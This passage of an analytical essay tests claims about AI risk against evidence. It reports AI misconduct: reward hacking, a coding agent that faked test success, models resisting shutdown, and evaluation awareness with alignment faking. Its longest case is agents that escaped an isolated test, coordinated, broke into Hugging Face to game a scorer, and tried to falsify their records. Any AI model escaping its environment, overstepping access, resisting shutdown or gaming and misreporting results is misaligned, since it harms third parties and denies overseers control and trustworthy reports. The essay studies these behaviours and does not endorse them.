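The evidence so far is below this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would mean productivity rose by only 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. They expect the gain per point to be rising.

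The result is sensitive to the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If we use that figure and keep the others the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

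Good's conclusion doesn't follow even if AI takes over all the research, because new ideas may become harder to find. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might speed up work that a computer can easily check, such as making algorithms faster, but improve more slowly at messier tasks.

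The claim about self-improvement has therefore survived only because different reasons now support it. This matters because a program that rewrote itself overnight on one computer might give no warning, whereas the present loop depends on companies, large numbers of chips and data centres, so other people can see it and sometimes slow it down. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

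### Exploiting the measure

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that scored its own rules of thumb by the value of what they helped to discover. One rule got a very high score by finding valuable discoveries and adding its name to the list of discoverers.

Specification gaming means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so instead of finishing the race it circled in a lagoon where the same targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

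A model that only learns to predict existing text has much less opportunity to game its training objective, because it can't change the text it has to predict. The problem became prominent again when developers trained language models on human ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so models learned to flatter. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a coding agent that had learned during training to end a program early, so that the tests never ran and the system recorded a success.

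Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that designers keep choosing flawed measures partly because people don't think to mention all their preferences. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". But a car designed only to avoid collisions drives too slowly.

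The claim about specification gaming is the only one of the four that has survived unchanged, because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of program, or even on machines. If a measure differs from what its designers want, and a search for high scores is thorough enough to find the difference, the search will necessarily favour whatever exploits it. In 1902, for example, the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and some people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. But the claim doesn't establish how much harm will result. A boat that goes round in circles to score points in a video game harms nobody, so an argument for catastrophe needs further premises.

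| Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI maximises an explicit utility function | Trained models have no such function written into them, though some rank outcomes consistently | Failed |
| Human values are too hard to specify for a machine to grasp them | Language models learned a good description of them from text | Failed; the separate claim that a machine may not care about them survives on new grounds |
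| An AI improves itself by rewriting its own code | AI speeds up research that also needs chips, data and usually people | Survived only after its grounds were replaced |
| Systems exploit flaws in the measure they are trained on | Examples recur wherever a system can raise its score without doing the task | Survived unchanged |

### Prediction or excuse?

People who restate a claim after every change of method may be getting closer to the truth, or they may be protecting a belief they would hold whatever happened. Astronomers have done both. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit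 without it.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it reasonable to revise a theory to meet a difficulty if the revision makes new predictions and some of them come true. The claim that AI systems game their specifications does fairly well by this standard. It implies that gaming should be rare where a system cannot influence its score and common where it can, which is roughly what happened as developers moved from training models to predict text to training them on ratings and tests. Much of this is hindsight, but anyone can use the same reasoning to predict what the next training method will do.

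Better measurements could also refute Cunningham and colleagues' version of self-improvement, by showing that the gain per point is well below the threshold. Vernor Vinge's original prediction of a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, was much harder to refute. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen, and that he called the process "not important". No change in how people build AI could therefore count against his prediction.

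A claim about a technology can be testable even if it doesn't depend on how the technology is built. Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines applies to diesel engines as well as steam engines, but a single engine that exceeded it would refute it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is a break with earlier technology. One is whether systems "materially improve" their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Stating the test in advance helps, but people could still argue for years about what counts as "materially".

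The claim that an AI may not care about human values is the hardest to test, because a machine that cares about people and one that only predicts what they approve of might behave identically for a long time. If defenders treat bad behaviour as evidence for their view and good behaviour as irrelevant, nothing a model does can count against it. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Vojta Kovarik avoided this problem by saying he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that users cannot trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

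We can also check whether people become less confident when they lose one of their reasons. Someone who used to give the complexity of human values as a main reason for pessimism should now be at least slightly more hopeful, unless another problem has got worse. In one reply to Barnett, that other problem is the opacity of deep learning, the method behind language models. According to the reply, the models' success is a small reason for hope, and this opacity is a much larger reason for concern. We may disagree about how much each reason should count, but this explains why the overall conclusion has not changed.

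Sceptics can also make their claims irrefutable, for example by saying that a computer will never really think and then deciding after each success that the task did not require thinking. The shifting meaning of "AI" makes this easy for both sides, because if the term always refers to the next system, no existing system can prove anyone wrong.

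## Experiments that vary training and instructions

AI researchers can train several copies of a model that differ in one respect, or give one model two sets of instructions, and compare the results. Historians can't run comparable experiments, such as repeating Soviet history without Ford's designs to see what kind of factory Soviet engineers would have built. If a dangerous behaviour disappears when AI researchers change one thing and leave the model's abilities much as they were, it was a contingent feature of the models they tested. If it persists, they learn less, because they may have changed the wrong thing.

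### Changing what a model reads

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from text that includes a lot of science fiction and research about AI that deceives people or refuses to be turned off. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers.

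Tice and colleagues trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most of the documents that discussed AI. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus a large number of invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1 per cent of each model's training text. The AI chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

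Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

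| What the model read | Bad choices on questions like the invented documents | Bad choices on the questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose badly half the time, so the 45 and 51 per cent may reflect a lack of settled preference more than a preference for the bad option. The bad examples also made no difference on the held-out questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to those questions.

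All four models then had the same further training, of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples now chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. Training on good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by between 2 and 4 percentage points.

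These models had the same design and size, and differed only in a small part of their training data. So a language model does not necessarily favor self-preservation or power when choosing between two written options. But making such a choice is much easier than carrying out a plan, which these models were too weak to do. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and without the reinforcement learning that developers now use to make agents.

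In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings. They expected the first kind to pursue instrumental goals more often, and they describe cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The power-seeking theorem would lead us to look for this sort of behaviour. But o1 differs from older chatbots in its abilities and data as well as its rewards, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing finished models.

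### Telling a model to let itself be shut down

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than training a new model, so researchers can run far more trials. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, asking for the next one after each answer. Partway through, it received a warning that its computer was about to shut down. If it still managed to answer later problems, Schlatter and colleagues counted this as resistance.

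*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Resistance varied widely across models and instructions. It depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, and on where this instruction appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

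Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda responded to an early report of these tests in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

This is good evidence that Gemini did not value its own survival for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because Omohundro's chess robot also resists being turned off only to finish something. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper gives the same cause, an incomplete task. But Omohundro expected such behaviour only where designers took no special care, and in this test a clearer instruction was enough to prevent it in Gemini.

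Clearer instructions worked less well on some other models. In an early round of the tests, OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted shutdown after being told that allowing it took priority over every other instruction. Unclear instructions therefore explain Gemini's behaviour better than that of OpenAI's models. The result for system prompts also fits poorly with Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, since developers intend system prompts to carry more authority than a user's instructions. However, a model may simply give more weight to whatever it read last.

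*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the tests give some support to the claim that leading models may resist shutdown in some situations. But it points out that resistance in this test would do no significant harm, and that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that keeps solving sums after someone tells it to stop has disobeyed, but we can't infer that it would also disobey if it had good reason to think that stopping mattered.

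### Letting AI search for the remedy

Researchers usually have time to try only a few ways of training a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for better ones. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, and used the results to improve their proposals. They worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and helping users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules. For all ten, the agents found training that improved the model's scores without making it much less capable.

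Chen and colleagues measured how far the new training closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, and human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started with 60 points out of 100 for honesty would therefore rise to 94 with the automated researchers' training and to 68 with the human researchers' training. The automated researchers reached their result by repeated testing, so their advantage may come as much from the number of attempts as from the quality of their ideas.

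An agent searching for high scores may find training that improves the scores more than the behaviour, which is another case of specification gaming. Chen and colleagues checked for this with tests the agents had not used, and with a separate audit in which a simulated user pressures the model over a long conversation. The best methods passed both checks and also worked on models more than four times as large. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier used an automated agent, in *A3*, to reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of rule-breaking. Both studies came from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic, so replication elsewhere would be useful.

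These results are strong evidence against the idea that deception or flattery is built into language models. They are less informative about dangers that nobody can test for well, since Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when agents do research that is hard to check, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. It adds that agents with the same weights and training may make the same mistakes, so a second agent's approval may provide less assurance than a second person's.

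### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of AI agents doing serious damage on their own came from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but each agent was still supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Many agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

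OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale.

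The test told each agent to exploit one particular flaw, but for many tasks this was impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions to the tasks more. On both accounts, they attacked it to get a good score. The agents also misunderstood the scorer, since they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never included.

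The agents collected passwords and access to other computers, much as Bostrom's list of convergent means would suggest. But they didn't consistently protect themselves. Some took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. One agent that had promised to take part wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, and then appears to have decided to go ahead. Another called off an experiment because it thought the risk to its score was too great. Several of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so if passing was their only aim, they had little reason to protect themselves.

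### Agent, training or test?

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. It also says that earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, so a few of the tasks OpenAI counts as solved may have been solved in ways nobody intended.

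This looks like a fault in the test, but people will give agents impossible tasks outside tests too. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open. The agent worked on it at length and then tried to get internet access it was not supposed to have.

The cooperation between agents seems to have come from training. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an approved tool, and later found that some had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. In METR's account, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. An agent trained only to work alone might have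 ignored the messages.

Training also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that cheating and attempts to get beyond the permitted environment had become more common as training went on. The review followed one model over time, so it avoids the main weakness of He and colleagues' comparison. But OpenAI did not train a second copy without the mistaken rewards, so we can't tell how much of the increase they caused.

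Persistence is harder to classify. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer it let them reason, and it gave some agents far more time than its products allow. The extra time was a feature of the test, but OpenAI also wants its products to be persistent. If persistence itself created the danger, the danger would be hard to avoid. But an agent can be persistent without being willing to use forbidden means.

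OpenAI's follow-up experiment supports this distinction. OpenAI gave models the same kind of security test, but with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In some cases, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. If this holds up, the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the original test. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and reports only the size of the fall, not the rates. Group attacks also may not become 100 times rarer. One agent started the main message board and hundreds followed, so one agent may be enough to start a group attack.

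Together, these causes support the claim that if training has rewarded an agent for getting a good score by any available means, and the permitted means can't work, then an agent that searches for long enough will probably try forbidden ones. None of these causes is a feature that every agent must have. The danger is still serious, because companies could easily recreate these conditions by accident, but they can reduce it by removing impossible tasks, correcting the rewards and giving clearer limits.

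Much of this explanation rests on OpenAI's own account. METR agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR's three investigators had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying about what it read, but they say they could not rule this out.

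The attack also had a human cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Either better training or a decision to stop the test that day might have prevented the attack.

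### When the test changes the behaviour

Researchers call a model's ability to tell when it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The usual worry is that such a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Tice and colleagues discuss a version in which a model recognises that it is in training and pretends to have the values its trainers want, so that training won't change its real preferences. If a model did this, a remedy could produce excellent scores while changing the model very little.

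At Hugging Face the effect seems to have been the opposite. The agents knew they were in a test, some had read the paper that described it, and they attacked a real company to pass. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. An agent with no scorer to fool would have had no reason to do any of this. Tests can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it would be in ordinary use.

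Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to change only one variable in an experiment. When OpenAI added its product instructions to the security test, it told the models to stay within bounds, but the instructions may also have made the test look like work for a customer. Either could explain the drop in bad behaviour. The first explanation would be more reassuring, because a model that follows limits only when it thinks the work is real could still do a lot of damage during a test, as the July agents did.

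Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing tests with records of what models do in everyday work. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with outside researchers. The investigations would aim to identify the motives behind the behaviour and how training and use produced them.

### Larger models and shared methods

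A remedy that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Tice and colleagues' models are far smaller than commercial models, and researchers can learn little about preventing long deceptions from models that can't carry them out. Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on larger models, but only up to about four and a half times the size. In Schlatter and colleagues' tests, the most capable models resisted shutdown the most. Greater capability may have caused this resistance, or it may have appeared only because developers had given those models more reinforcement learning. To find out which, researchers would have to train equally capable models with different rewards.

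Tice and colleagues cite evidence that early training has a stronger lasting effect on larger models. If so, as models grow, good examples in the early training text could become more useful, and anything harmful that models learn from the same text could become harder to remove.

A behaviour seen in models from several companies may come from their shared training methods and not from AI as such. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. This is good evidence that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. But the companies train their models in similar ways, on much of the same public text, and then reward them for passing automatically scored tasks. Soviet factories resembled American ones partly for a similar reason, since they used American designs.

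Differences between models are more informative here. If some leading models allow a shutdown while others of similar ability resist it, resistance can't be an unavoidable result of that ability. If every leading model shows the same behaviour, the best test would be to build an equally capable system by a different method, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, and see whether it behaves the same way.

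## Accounts that tie AI risk to firms, states and institutions

Leading AI companies train their models in similar ways because people at those companies decided to, and people also decide when to stop a risky test. Several writers therefore look for the cause of AI risk in organisations rather than in the models. Their accounts also make general claims about what technology does, and these too can be tested against history, even though the accounts seem safe from the charge of essentialism because firms and governments change over time.

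### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They meant the title as a description of present AI, a prediction about future AI and advice on how to treat it. The journalist Derek Thompson explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

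Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Narayanan's slides on the essay, a language model is an invention and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change what they expect from software. Inventions can come quickly, but they think diffusion moves only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors for decades, until they stopped arranging their machines around one central shaft and redesigned the building and the work.

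Radiology has followed this pattern so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to an article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Hinton has since withdrawn that claim.

Slow diffusion gives people time to notice faults, but the essay's case for safety depends more on control. Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it). They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

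On this account, the main cause of risk is careless use. A hospital that let a model prescribe drugs unsupervised would be dangerous for much the same reason as a factory that ran a boiler without a safety valve. The remedies are also familiar, such as restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor add resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the failures these measures don't prevent. A review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't count against laws that address harms from current systems, such as deepfakes.

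Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition always makes firms reckless, citing self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after Cruise lost its Californian permits over an accident in 2023. Waymo, which had a better safety record, is still in business. But cars have accidents on public roads, where passengers, insurers and regulators can see them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers who could have switched to a competitor.

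The attack also exposes a weakness in the distinction between capability and power. Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face. They got it because they were good enough at breaking into computers. At least in computer security, then, a sufficiently capable system can obtain some power for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions, since its staff received an alarm two weeks earlier and let the test continue. They would be right, and this neglect makes the incident look more like an industrial accident than a revolt. But their account then depends on companies taking such precautions, which OpenAI, a leading company, failed to do.

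### Losing control slowly

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) agree in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI may spread through society step by step, but they don't find this reassuring. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less and less reason to consider what people want.

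*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how they expect this to happen. Firms use AI to replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI produces more and more of the culture, and may exploit people's weaknesses in the process. Governments end up with an effective bureaucracy run by AI and no working means of democratic participation. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any machine seizing power.

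The claim is that if institutions respond to people only as far as they need them, and AI removes that need, then institutions will necessarily stop responding. The first condition has some historical support, since rulers who live on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens than rulers who have to tax them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and its democracy is still healthy. Institutions may therefore keep serving people for some time after they stop needing them, if people have already secured rights that are hard to take away.

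Jedlička mainly objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. He notes that the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse. He finds the same fault in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related scenario, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses accumulate until society collapses. He considers both accounts still technologically deterministic because they extend present trends and leave out conflict.

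Jedlička gives many examples of conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. He expects more conflict, partly because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost their jobs or independence to it.

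Not all of these examples help his case. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters did much better, but they succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power, and a strike does an employer no harm if the strikers' work is no longer needed.

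The disagreement is largely about timing. If people see the danger while firms and governments still depend on them, they can demand laws, taxes or protected jobs, and Jedlička is right that a scenario without such demands is incomplete. If they notice only after that dependence has ended, Kulveit and colleagues may be right that protest achieves little. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off any revolution, but he doesn't show that it would fail. Soldiers and police officers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but machines might not refuse.

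Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before anyone builds such AI. He also expects results to differ from place to place, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over what companies may release.

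In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related complaint that popular writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) treat it less as a technology than as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. Institutions have often lasted through great changes in technology, but usually with different people in charge, so their survival alone wouldn't show that Kulveit and colleagues were wrong.

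### Believing that the path is fixed

Some writers think that predictions about AI are part of the danger. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They argue that the two camps disagree less about computers than about history. The camps differ on whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how long a period of history a forecaster should consider, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

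People on both sides have fitted curves to the past, with poor results. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production and predicted that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that such growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising, though Modis had warned that his forecast was notional.

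Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never be fully answerable, which seems too pessimistic about the last one. They cite evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which counts against runaway progress unless AI can make up the loss. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of how much AI adds to research also bear on this question, and better data could settle part of it.

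Fisher and Severini are more persuasive when they warn about the effects of belief. In 1993 Vernor Vinge included human rivalry among his reasons for expecting a singularity, arguing that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to build it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

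Technology and Society describes an earlier race of this kind. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, in which American scientists tried to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Belief in a rival was enough to start the race, but the Americans could build a bomb only because the physics was right.

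Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), looked for such beliefs in one text from each of three camps that agree on little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, warns of extinction and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks free markets and more technology will solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) fears that AI will deepen existing inequalities unless the communities it affects have a say in building it or refusing to build it. The paper finds that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends.

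Oldenburg and Papyshev give too little weight to the word "unless". A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will spread unless he takes antibiotics is not a fatalist. She is stating a conditional necessity, and she does so because the patient can still change the outcome. If the three texts overlook other remedies, as Oldenburg and Papyshev argue, they can be criticized for that, but it does not make them determinist. One text per camp is also a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that they have not traced how such ideas reach policymakers.

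Milton Mueller rejects the idea of a fixed path. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, describes AGI as an illusion that distracts governments. Georgia Tech, his university, reports that he found no agreed definition of AGI, and that he thinks computer scientists are so impressed by how AI works that they neglect its social and historical context. He thinks society shapes how far AI can go, and that the right policy depends on the application.

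This works well for a program that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can test before hospitals buy it, but less well for a general agent that can do many jobs, because no single regulator is responsible for it. "Society" also covers people with very unequal influence. The decision to continue the July test belonged to a few OpenAI employees, and Hugging Face had no say in it. Feenberg would call this operational autonomy and would ask how the people affected could get a voice in such decisions.

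### Is "normal" another essence?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, but their phrase "normal technology" sounds like a claim that in every period technology spreads slowly and people stay in charge of it. If this were their whole argument, they would be essentialists in Feenberg's sense.

Their historical cases show that the speed of diffusion varies. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, but most American adults owned a smartphone within seven years of the first iPhone. The speed depended on conditions such as how much the buyer had to rebuild and who was liable for mistakes. Diffusion therefore has to be slow only under certain conditions. For AI, these hold in a hospital, which needs approval, insurance and retrained staff, but they hardly hold for an office worker who opens a chatbot in a browser, or for an AI company that gives its own engineers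 its newest model.

People kept control of earlier machines, such as steam engines, but none of those machines could make plans to get round its operators. That long record is weak evidence about whether people can control an AI system that can look for a way out of its test environment.

Makrehchi draws a similar lesson from a longer list of cases, including writing, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. He argues that none was a true singularity, because people eventually brought each under new rules and institutions, but he thinks AI could be an exception. Another reason for caution is that nobody would be around to list an invention that had ended human government. Nuclear weapons have also existed for only about eighty years, with several narrow escapes.

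Narayanan and Kapoor have partly anticipated such objections. In the original essay they say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they ask why anyone should state a worldview that is "almost tautological". They answer that it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, and that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also find it strange that the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 won them new readers, and suggest that people persuaded by the release may not have understood the thesis.

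These accounts rightly do not rest on one weak model. By the same reasoning, one strong model shouldn't count against them, so the quality of new models is weak evidence about whether they are right. Better evidence would be how quickly organisations come to depend on AI, and whether people keep real control of it as that happens.

"Control" is also ambiguous. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts whether the label "normal technology" suits a world in which human chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor might count these executives as in control because they could overrule the AI at any time, but Kulveit and colleagues would say they were losing control. We could test this by checking how often the executives overrule the AI, and what happens to their firms when they do.

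Other critics think the essay understates how unusual AI is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, including its critics, would like it to be true. That may explain why people believe the essay, but it isn't evidence against the essay's claims, and many people also enjoy believing that they live at a turning point in history.

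### How fast firms are adopting AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The models improved much faster on some tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Broader measures rose more steadily. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

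Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between models and use, but it is harder to say how long it will last. The share of firms using AI will take nearly five years to reach half if it keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, but less than three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Eight months of data is too little to show which curve is right. Modis and the people who expect exponential growth have a similar dispute on a larger scale.

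The Census figure also gives a barber's shop the same weight as a national bank. Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of surveyed firms that report any effect on their earnings has stayed at 37 per cent. So far these firms look rather like early owners of electric motors, who had the machines but had not yet reorganised the work.

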